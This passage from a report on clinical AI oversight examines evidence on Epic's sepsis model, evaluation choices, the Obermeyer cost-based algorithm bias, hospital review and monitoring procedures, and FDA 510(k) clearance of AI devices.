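Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using a single regression formula, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it in four health systems that had retrained it and were using it for live alerts. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

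| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

This time the results matched Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. Version 2 also performed better than version 1 in every system. At the same sensitivity, version 1's positive predictive value was only 7% to 14%.

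The differences between hospitals matter as much as the improvement. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the cases it caught with its own threshold of 14. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The model ranked patients least accurately at Michigan and Oregon, whose hospitals treat the most complex cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections that begin before admission than those that develop in hospital.

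The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, it gave warning in at most about 42% of all cases there.

Version 2 seems much better than version 1 at identifying patients before doctors suspect sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis), the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, but only for lactate. The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when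 they left out scores from after the first lactate order, and did not fall when they left out scores from after culture or antibiotic orders. They write that there was no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, which fits the results for cultures and antibiotics but not the lactate result.

As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. The older results were therefore still relevant to many patients three years after version 2 came out.

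### Counting patients or counting predictions

A model that produces a new score every 15 minutes may make hundreds of predictions about one patient. Researchers can judge it once per hospital stay or once per prediction, and the choice can greatly change the result. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) judged version 2 of a sepsis model both ways, using 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. They did not retrain the model locally, and they hid its scores from staff.

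For the count by stay, the researchers used each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest score of the whole stay. For the count by prediction, every hour they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

| Unit counted | AUC | Positive predictive value | False alerts per true alert |
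|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stay | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

Suppose a patient sets off alerts on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday morning, and develops sepsis on Wednesday afternoon. If the model is scored once per stay, it has made one correct prediction. If each prediction is scored separately, Wednesday's alert is correct, but Monday's and Tuesday's are false. Patients without sepsis also tend to have little time to set off a false alarm, as their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

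Part of the fall in AUC probably comes from the hourly comparison. Each hour's figure includes only patients still in the hospital, and the healthiest, who are easiest to tell apart from someone developing sepsis, have often gone home. Other researchers who counted by prediction got much better results. Dutta and colleagues, for example, found an AUC of 0.84 with the same eight-hour window. Their hospitals had retrained the model, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the two studies' AUCs were close when counted by stay (0.89 and 0.86). So "prediction-level AUC" is not a single standard measure either.

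The right unit depends on what staff do with an alert. If a hospital puts flagged patients on a watchlist for the rest of their stay, Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would need to check four to eight alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis at any point. If an alert instead calls a nurse to the bedside because sepsis may be close, staff would need to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops it within 12 hours.

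Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They think early false alarms muted later alerts that would have come just before sepsis began. The simulation may underrate the model, because a nurse who saw the first alert might watch the patient more closely anyway.

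### Who counts as having sepsis

No single test settles whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers apply a written definition to the records. Dutta and colleagues compared three of them on the same 198,494 visits, with the model running silently:

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
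| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

An advocate of the model could accurately quote an AUC of 0.94 and a critic 0.85, because the figure depends on how sepsis is defined. The definition with the highest AUC didn't produce the most reliable alerts. At thresholds that balanced missed cases against false alarms, 11.4% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition and 6.8% by SEP-1, partly because SEP-1 counts far fewer people as cases.

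Definitions based on treatment also hide some of the worst mistakes. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If the doctors and the model both missed a case and the patient was never treated, the study would count the lack of an alert as correct. The 60% sensitivity therefore applies only to cases that doctors eventually treated.

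### Alerts that change the outcome

A useful alert can make itself look wrong. If a model warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and the staff prevent it, the records show an alert with no deterioration after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without the alerts, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would deteriorate. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of the 40 cases:

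| | Without a response | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 10 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |

The model's predictions are as good as before and the hospital has 30 fewer emergencies, but a manager who looked only at the recorded accuracy might switch the model off.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction to the recorded positive predictive value. They divide the share of all patients whose deterioration the alerts prevented by the share of patients flagged, then add the result to the recorded value. For example, if the recorded value is 10%, the alerts prevented deterioration in 3% of all patients, and 10% of patients were flagged, the corrected value is 10% + (3% ÷ 10%), or 40%. In their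 simulations, alerts that raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points made the recorded value about 65% too low, and the correction recovered the true value.

The difficulty is finding out how many cases the alerts prevented. This requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, and an unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients could bias that estimate. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so hospitals can't yet apply it to Epic's model.

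A hospital could get a direct answer by withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients. Ansari and colleagues object that this could put patients at risk once staff depend on the model. The objection is strongest for a model with proven benefits. It still applies to some extent to the sepsis model, because the hospitals Wong and colleagues studied relied so heavily on its alerts that the researchers considered a silent test impossible.

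With sepsis, the bias can also work in the opposite direction and make a model look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, the patient may then be counted as a case the model correctly predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They found that sepsis rates in all four systems stayed close to earlier levels after version 2 arrived, but version 1 had already been sending alerts, so the earlier rates may have contained the same bias.

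The silent studies are more reassuring. Staff at Mass General Brigham and the Boston hospitals never saw the scores, so the scores could not have influenced their orders. The AUCs there, calculated per hospital stay, were 0.89 and 0.86, both within the range for the live systems. Self-confirming alerts are therefore unlikely to explain most of version 2's measured accuracy.

### Changing patients and late results

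A model can also perform differently because its patients have changed. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared version 1's alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

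This was a change in workload and may not have been a loss of accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The researchers did not check how many alerts were correct. Hospitals can count alerts the same day, without waiting for a diagnosis. The count can't show what has gone wrong, but it can prompt a hospital to investigate. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in version 2's weekly accuracy, although their data covered less than six months.

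Some models predict outcomes that may appear too late to give much warning that the model is getting worse. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives death and second cancers as examples, and suggests also monitoring an earlier result, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. A fall in accuracy on the early result would be a reason to investigate, but a model could get worse at predicting later deaths while remaining good at predicting those within five days.

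### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

All these studies assume that the model was built to predict the right thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, tested that assumption for a commercial algorithm that health systems used to offer extra care to patients with complex needs. They had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. They also had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the target its makers had trained it to predict, which outside researchers rarely get.

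That target was the cost of a patient's care in the following year. Judged by cost, the algorithm treated Black and white patients similarly. Among patients in the top 5% of risk scores, the following year's care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so an audit of the algorithm's accuracy alone would probably have found no problem.

The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with how ill patients were. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues link this to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination in healthcare. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but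 it learned to predict lower spending for Black patients and so gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients.

The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows the scale of the disparity, but a hospital couldn't make those swaps in advance, because they depend on knowing how ill each patient will turn out to be.

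A more practical test was to train new algorithms on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The change made predictions of cost somewhat worse, which seems a minor drawback for a programme meant to help the sick. The patients ranked highest by the illness-based algorithm accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost-based one.

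Doctors had the final say on many enrolments but corrected little of the bias, probably because they were choosing from a list that the algorithm had already ordered. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Selecting at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and selecting those with the most predicted illness at each score would have made it 26.9%.

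The published study did not name the algorithm or its developer, as Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted. A patient or hospital reading it could not tell whether it concerned them. Obermeyer has since blamed the people who choose what algorithms predict, telling Healthcare Innovation in *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* that "we should be getting angry at ourselves". Seven years after the study, Agyei cites both this algorithm and the Epic Sepsis Model as examples of unclear responsibility in clinical AI.

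Some later studies compare a model's accuracy across groups of patients, which is useful but only part of what Obermeyer and colleagues did. Wong and colleagues found no major disparity by race, sex or age in version 2 beyond what differences in sepsis rates would explain. Tuttle and colleagues found similar accuracy across racial groups, but an AUC of 0.75 for patients over 69, compared with 0.86 or more for younger patients. Both studies measured accuracy against a definition of sepsis that depends on doctors' orders. If doctors left sepsis untreated more often in one group, those cases would be missing from the records, and the comparison could look fair.

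### Whether patients benefited

None of these accuracy figures shows that the sepsis model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests it might. It compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts from version 1, and found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital with sepsis. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are more alert to sepsis may also diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 sepsis patients die, and the hospital then starts to diagnose 50 milder cases of whom one dies, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though no one was saved. A randomised trial that followed everyone at risk, diagnosed or not, would avoid this problem.

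Published results are also a selective sample. Hospitals may not publish disappointing findings, and Patel and colleagues warn that excluding papers without an AUC could have inflated their averages. The Houston study, which found a sensitivity of 14.7%, reports no AUC, so their review could not have included it. However, Epic's reports were not always too favourable. Its average AUC for the Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient will die or need intensive care, was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.79 from outside tests.

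Research hospitals also have staff who can carry out such studies, and many other hospitals do not. Wong and colleagues examined data from nine hospitals in four health systems, equivalent to a little over 1% of the number of hospitals using version 2 in August 2025.

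## Review by developers and hospitals

Any hospital can examine an AI tool before switching it on and keep checking it afterwards, though most will never appear in a published study. The developer knows how it built the model, while the hospital holds the patients' records and decides whether staff see the alerts. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association assigns distinct responsibilities to developers, healthcare organisations and doctors.

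An invented example shows what the reviews involve. A hospital has 20 wards and 20,000 inpatient stays a year, of which 800 involve sepsis. Its head of emergency medicine wants to buy a new sepsis alert.

### The developer's disclosure

The hospital first asks the developer for a written account of the tool. The Coalition for Health AI, an American alliance of health systems and technology companies, publishes a standard form for such accounts, the *Assurance Reporting Checklist (ARC) for Trustworthy Health AI* (2024). A reporter answers yes-or-no questions and attaches evidence, and a reviewer marks whether each criterion is met. Both initial and date their entries, so anyone with the form can later check what the developer claimed. A developer can complete the form for its own managers, and a hospital can demand the evidence before buying the tool.

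For a sepsis alert, the hospital most needs to know what exactly the model predicts, how the developer defined a case, whether the inputs include doctors' own orders, and how many patients the tool flagged before treatment began. With honest answers, hospitals would have known that Epic had tested its first sepsis model against billing codes and used antibiotics as an input. They would also have known that the algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues predicted cost, and that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a treatment recommendation tool that Agyei examines, was trained partly on invented patients.

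Developers can't disclose evidence that nobody has gathered. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for studies of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three were linked to an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

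Disclosures also go out of date. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University's health policy institute, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) advise hospitals to make vendors announce any new version that may affect patient safety. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that a hospital also keep its own record of the version it is running, since the hospital remains responsible for authorising the tool.

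### The committee's risk screen

Someone at the hospital then has to decide how closely to examine the tool. Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe how their own large American health system does this in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*. The leader responsible for deploying the tool fills in a form with the problem to solve, the intended use, the expected benefits and the worst that could happen. A data scientist then works through ten screening questions, such as whether the tool could do more than minor harm and whether users would struggle to understand how it reached its output. About half of the tools pass and skip the longer review. A sepsis alert can't skip it, because one of the questions is whether the tool supports diagnosis or treatment.

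In the longer review, a tool counts as high-risk if the business owner can't show substantial evidence that its benefits outweigh its risks. It then goes to a committee with clinical, legal, ethical and technical members, which can approve it under high-risk conditions, limit it to a pilot or research study, or reject it. The review produces a summary statement and an entry in the hospital's inventory of AI tools. Joyce and colleagues want the inventory to also name the person accountable for each tool, because hospitals often have nobody clearly in that position.

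A screen like this might have caught the fault in the cost-based algorithm, since two of the screen's questions concern unequal treatment. But a reviewer who checked only the algorithm's accuracy in each group would have missed it. To catch it, the reviewer would have had to compare the problem stated on the form (finding patients who need extra care) with what the model predicted (spending).

The committee also reviews only the tools brought to it. FAIR-AI excludes physical devices that contain AI because the FDA regulates them, and a vendor may add AI to software that a hospital already uses. The business owner also has some influence over the result, since a tool can return to the low-risk group if a discussion between the business owner and the data scientist changes the answers to the screening questions. Sometimes the change will be correct because the first answers came from a misunderstanding,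 but the hospital should record who made it and why.

A central review board at Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, examines digital tools that Mayo staff have built. Mayo set up the board in 2022, and most of its voting members are practising doctors, according to *Embedding Internal Accountability Into Health Care Institutions* (Loufek, Vidal and colleagues, 2024). For most tools, the developers spend a few hours describing what they have built, and regulatory experts review it in 30 minutes. Loufek and colleagues say that these developers must still meet Mayo's standards for software and AI. A tool that the FDA might regulate gets a full review of about two weeks. The board mainly works out whether US law treats a tool as a medical device and recommends ways to reduce its risks. A tool could fall outside the FDA's remit and still be inaccurate, so this review cannot replace a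 test on patients' data.

Some hospitals also consult patients. Stanford Health Care does this before deploying a tool, through its Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for AI, according to *Patients Are Auditing Hospital AI Tools* (Yesil, 2026). The patients worried that automated summaries would miss personal details and that screens would replace human contact, concerns that an accuracy test would not reveal. Mayo has a similar board of patients and community members that advises the institution's leaders on particular projects, according to *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence*. These panels give their views but do not examine a system's records against set criteria, so the word "auditing" in Yesil's title is too strong. Yesil notes that detailed consultation cannot keep pace with software updates, so a panel may be more useful for deciding what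 patients should be told about a tool than for checking each version.

### Local validation

The hospital's data team can now run the model on past patients. In the example, it uses last year's 20,000 stays and the threshold that the vendor recommends:

| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays with an alert | 3,000, or about 8 a day |
| Of these, stays with sepsis | 450 |
| Sensitivity | 56% (450 of 800) |
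| Positive predictive value | 15% (450 of 3,000) |
| Sepsis cases flagged before staff had ordered a culture or antibiotics | 180 |

The last row matters most. The hospital would answer about 17 alerts for each patient whom the tool noticed before the staff did. If each alert takes a nurse ten minutes, that would be 500 hours a year, or nearly three hours for each early warning. The committee might accept that for a disease that kills quickly, but it can weigh the time only if someone has calculated it. Joyce and colleagues likewise recommend comparing a tool with the decisions and outcomes of current care, where this makes sense.

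The team's report should state the definition of sepsis, the threshold and the results for each group of patients. Hospitals that had done this for Epic's first model could have found its weakness before relying on it. FAIR-AI lets a hospital skip local validation when outside evidence is strong enough, or when the developer's data closely resemble its own, as may happen with X-rays. Epic's second sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different health systems, which is a reason to use that exemption sparingly for models that use hospital records.

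Testing on past records can make a model look more accurate than it would be in use. A record may list a blood result under the time when a nurse drew the sample, although the laboratory took another hour to report it. The test would then give the model the result an hour before it was available. Local validation also tests a model against whatever target the developer chose, so the cost-based algorithm would probably have passed.

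### The silent trial and the pilot

A silent trial shows whether results reach the model in time and how many alerts it would send, without the alerts affecting anyone's diagnosis or treatment. At the example hospital, an eight-week trial would include about 460 alerts and 123 cases of sepsis. The 95% margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way for the positive predictive value and 9 points for the sensitivity, so the trial could reveal a serious fault but not a small decline.

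Before launch, a hospital should test the model without showing its alerts to staff, because it may not get another chance once staff depend on them. The Coalition for Health AI therefore puts this silent evaluation first, with one checkpoint before a small pilot and another before full use.

To learn what people will do with an alert, which a silent trial can't show, the hospital turns the tool on in two wards for eight weeks and records how soon someone sees each patient, what they do and why they dismiss an alert. Two average wards would have about 46 alerts and 12 cases of sepsis in that time. A senior nurse could review all of them, but they are far too few to show whether the tool prevents deaths.

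A pilot could have caught the problem at Penda's Kenyan clinics, where officers at first left many red alerts unresolved. It could also have caught the problem in Thailand, another of Agyei's cases, where an eye-screening model rejected many photographs that nurses had taken in poorly lit clinics. Pilots can mislead if the hospital picks its most enthusiastic wards, because the others may ignore the same alerts. They also take staff and money. Wells and colleagues found that many tools lacked the evidence needed for routine use and first required a pilot or more research, which either the hospital or the vendor had to pay for.

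### Monitoring and the power to pause

Once the alert is running everywhere, the hospital needs to decide what would make it stop. FAIR-AI requires the business owner to attest at regular intervals that staff still use the tool for its approved purpose, that the data and working routines have not changed substantially, that the benefits have appeared, and that no unforeseen risks or regulatory concerns have arisen. For a risk that the first review identified, the owner must also report on how it has developed, with measurements where possible. An attestation without a number leaves room for wishful thinking, so the hospital in the example sets its limits in advance:

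| Measure | Expected | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day | 8 | More than 16 on three days running |
| Correct alerts over four weeks | 15% | Below 10% |
| Sepsis cases flagged before staff acted, per quarter | 45 of 200 | Fewer than 30 |

The limits have to allow for chance. There are about 230 alerts in four weeks, and if the true share of correct ones stayed at 15%, the recorded share would fall below the 10% limit in only about one period in a hundred. If the true share dropped to 8%, the hospital would have about an 84% chance of noticing within one period. A higher limit would catch smaller declines but cause more needless pauses. There is little research to guide the choice, and *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on particular monitoring methods as sparse.

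Counting alerts would have given an early warning about Epic's first model when the pandemic began. The other two measures depend on a diagnosis, so they take longer and leave out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised.

The head of emergency medicine asked for the tool, so the hospital gives the power to pause it to someone else, Ruth Hallam, the director of patient safety. She can switch off the alerts at any hour without calling a meeting, and a deputy can do so when she is away. If a measure passes its limit, she must either pause the tool or explain in writing why she has not. She is accountable for that decision to the quality committee of the hospital's board, which can question and overrule her. When she changes jobs, the hospital has to reassign the duty, a step on Joyce and colleagues' list of tasks.

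### Incident review

An incident review starts with one patient rather than the totals used in monitoring. At Duke Health, a hospital network in North Carolina, staff who report a safety problem can flag that AI was involved. The usual investigation then also includes an AI specialist with clinical training, a monitor from the governance team, and the tool's clinical and technical owners. They record how serious the event was, what caused it and what they will change, even if nobody was harmed. Joyce and colleagues explain that such near misses are often more common than injuries and can expose a weakness before it hurts someone. Duke also counts events by tool and location, and records complaints separately, on issues such as usability and fairness.

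This kind of investigation could explain errors that involve both the model and its user, such as when a health worker in Kano deleted the malaria test against the model's advice. Interviewing the health worker might reveal why that happened, which counting correct and incorrect advice would not.

The method depends on somebody noticing that AI played a part. Patients and their families often detect harm early, but Joyce and colleagues point out that hospital AI is largely invisible to them. A missed alert is also hard to report, because a nurse who receives no warning has no reason to think of the model. The hospital could look for missed alerts by checking the model's scores for every patient who received sepsis treatment late. Incident reports would have been even less likely to expose the cost-based algorithm, because patients who were never offered extra care would not have known that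 a score had ruled them out.

The Coalition for Health AI's (2024) checklist for tools already in use includes a harm-reporting system for patients that is free from business interests and open to people who speak other languages. It also includes an audit trail that independent reviewers can read and that records who used the tool and how its output led to a decision. Without that trail, an investigator may have to rely on people's memories of what was on the screen.

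### How often hospitals carry out these reviews

The evidence suggests that many hospitals skip some of this work, especially after launch. About a quarter of American hospitals used FDA-cleared AI for medical images in 2022 but did little comprehensive piloting or monitoring, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025). Practice may have improved since 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance* describes a study that found weaknesses even at well-resourced university hospitals. Some had thorough procedures, some were adapting old ones, and at others a single person decided whether to use a model, without consistent requirements for evaluating it.

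*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) is a short report on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that monitoring was "entirely absent", which goes too far because a paper about building a model may leave out what the hospital did later. Even if about one in five deployments reported such oversight, a random sample of 12 could include none of them. The report also doesn't name the review, so readers can't easily check how the studies were chosen or what counted as formal.

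*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a survey of earlier reviews, concludes more cautiously that oversight after launch exists but is incompletely specified and unevenly put into practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* adds that the best evidence on live monitoring comes from a few studies, mainly in wealthy countries and weighted towards radiology. At Bryan Health, an American hospital group that Joyce and colleagues present as an example, five specialist groups each have a 12-question assessment for proposed tools, but the criteria for monitoring tools after launch were still being prepared in early 2026.

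It is also hard to tell how well the more developed schemes work, because the people who run them wrote most of the accounts. One of the white paper's three authors belongs to the Duke programme it describes. The article on Mayo's board still has question marks beside the numbers of requests and reviews, so they cannot be used to measure the board's work.

### Self-interest, cost and the power to stop a tool

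Developers want to sell their products, and managers who have championed a tool may not want to hear that it has failed. FAIR-AI's attestations come from the business owner, who has often argued for the tool. Joyce and colleagues would reduce this conflict by having a separate team oversee the deployment, with no members in common if possible. The hospital's interests also differ from the vendor's, since its own nurses answer the false alarms. Researchers at the University of Michigan used data from their own hospital's patients to expose the weakness of Epic's first model. A hospital's check on the developer is weakest when the hospital built the tool itself, as with those that Mayo's board reviews, and an outside reviewer would be most useful there.

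Small hospitals would find this kind of review harder. One with 2,000 stays a year and the same rate of sepsis would see only about 12 cases in an eight-week silent trial, so its estimate of the tool's sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way. It would need more than a year and a half to match the larger hospital's eight-week precision. It may also have no data scientist. Wells and colleagues suggest regional partnerships for reviewing high-risk tools, but warn that relying entirely on other organisations' evaluations can introduce bias and conflicts of interest.

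Shared data can help with the statistics. The American College of Radiology collects results from certain AI tools at many hospitals, reports back to each hospital and can spot a decline in performance sooner than a single hospital could. A small hospital can also do the simplest checks alone. If it gets fewer than one sepsis alert a day, a nurse could look up what happened to every flagged patient, and the hospital would soon know whether most of its alerts were false. It would still need the pooled data to learn much about missed cases.

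Review also takes time, and people Wells and colleagues interviewed feared that bureaucracy would make their health system fall behind. One response is to send half of the tools through a short screen. In *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology*, a large British teaching hospital reports that its radiology AI board, patient group and shared testing environment let it bring approved tools into use faster.

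A hospital may complete all the paperwork and still be unable to stop a bad tool. The Coalition for Health AI states that its checklist is not a pass-or-fail test. In one of its sample entries, the reporter discloses that Black patients had more emergency admissions than other patients at the same risk threshold. The reviewer marks the criterion as partly met and asks how the developer chose the threshold, but nothing on the form prevents the hospital from using the tool while it waits for an answer. Similarly, Mayo's board makes recommendations, which other committees and executives use in their decisions.

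These documents establish what the hospital knew and when, which is still useful to someone with the authority to act on them. FAIR-AI gives its committee that authority at the start by letting it refuse a tool, and Wells and colleagues insist that the staff who screen requests must be able to reject those without adequate documentation. After launch, someone must also have the authority to pause a tool that people have come to depend on, so Joyce and colleagues ask that the plan for pausing it include a substitute procedure. If the nurses in the example no longer practise the checks they used before the alert was introduced, Hallam could not switch it off without leaving patients less protected than they were before they had it.

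## Review by regulators, accreditors and independent auditors

Hallam can switch off the sepsis alert on every ward of her own hospital. She can't stop its sale to other hospitals, make the vendor open its files or order anyone to compensate a patient. Outsiders hold those powers, and none of them holds all three:

| Reviewer | What it examines | What it can demand | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
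| Regulator | A product that its maker sells for a medical purpose | Evidence before sale, injury reports afterwards, access for inspectors | Refusal, warnings, recalls, court action |
| Accreditor | An organisation's policies, and whether staff follow them | Documents and interviews, as a condition of its certificate | Loss of the certificate |
| Independent auditor | One system in one setting | Only what a contract or a law allows | Nothing directly |
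| Court | One injury, and the conduct of those involved | Documents and testimony | Damages |

### Clearance by similarity

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and asks for more evidence as the risk rises. Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k). A company using it names a similar device already on sale, known as the predicate, and argues that the new one is "substantially equivalent", instead of showing from scratch that its product is safe and works. Both devices must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company also has to show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.

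Suppose a company has written a program that finds bleeding in brain scans, and a rival already sells one. The company can run its program on 300 stored scans that specialists have already read, calculate the sensitivity and specificity, and compare them with the rival's. The FDA may ask for more, but 510(k) clearance does not require prospective human testing, in which researchers follow new patients from the moment someone uses the device (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). Stored scans are fair evidence of what the program can detect, but not of whether a tired radiologist will accept its mistakes or whether patients will get treatment sooner.

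The predicate may itself have entered the market by comparison with an older device. After several such steps, a new program can differ a good deal from the last device tested on patients, even if each difference was small.

Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports on a study by George Siontis and colleagues of the public files on 903 AI devices. Of these, 877 had come through 510(k) and 22 through the "de novo" route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The researchers found mention of a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%). For almost a quarter of the 903, the maker stated that it had done no such study, and for almost a fifth the files had no information either way. Among the 505 studies, the most common design was retrospective, using data that already existed. Only 28.7% gave results by sex and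 23.2% by age, so a hospital with mostly elderly patients would usually have had to find out for itself how a device performs on them.

AI also changes faster than most devices, and a substantial change to a cleared device normally needs a new 510(k). A maker can now submit a plan for future updates with the product. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker may make those updates without a new 510(k) for each one. This suits software that improves every few months, but it makes the FDA's judgement depend on how well the maker tests its own updates.

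### Products outside the device rules

The FDA has authority over software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. A law from 2016 exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it satisfies four conditions:

- It does not analyse images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with ordinary medical information about a patient.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional and not to the patient.
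- The professional can check the basis of each recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

A tool like Penda's AI Consult, which comments on a clinician's notes and gives reasons, might well be exempt from FDA regulation. FDA guidance from 2022 treated sepsis alarms as regulated because staff facing an emergency have little time to check the reasoning. The agency loosened other parts of that guidance in January 2026.

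Chatbots for the public fail the third condition, but many escape regulation as devices for a different reason. A product is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and regulators judge intention largely by what the maker claims. OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. People still ask it whether to go to hospital, the use that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested. The rule has a purpose, because a regulator that looked only at how people use a product would have to regulate search engines too. But it also lets a company decide, by how it describes a product, whether anyone reviews that product before the public gets it.

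British law applies a similar test of intended purpose. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes recent guidance on ambient voice technology, which turns a spoken consultation into written notes. Products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not regulated as medical devices. A summary that omits an allergy could still injure someone. Under the guidance, users should consider for themselves what they need to use these products safely.

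Many British products that do count as devices get little outside scrutiny either. Their makers place them in Class I, the lowest risk category, and register them without an independent check. According to HTN, this limits understanding of their risks and benefits.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking for views on risk assessment, review before sale and monitoring afterwards. The agency proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A program that drafts a leaflet for a doctor to edit would score low on both, and one that orders drugs by itself would score high on both. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports this structure but asks for refinements.

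The scale for independence can understate the influence of a device that only advises. A radiologist who reads a mammogram with a suggestion from AI formally makes the decision, but the radiologists whom Dratsch and colleagues studied often followed wrong suggestions. An advisory device can therefore have nearly the same effect as one that decides, and a regulator would need evidence from users to know whether it does.

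The paper creates no new duties. It had drawn more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI: Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*.

### What the recall studies found

When a device turns out to have a fault, its maker may recall it. Sending hospitals a software correction can count as a recall, even if the product stays in use.

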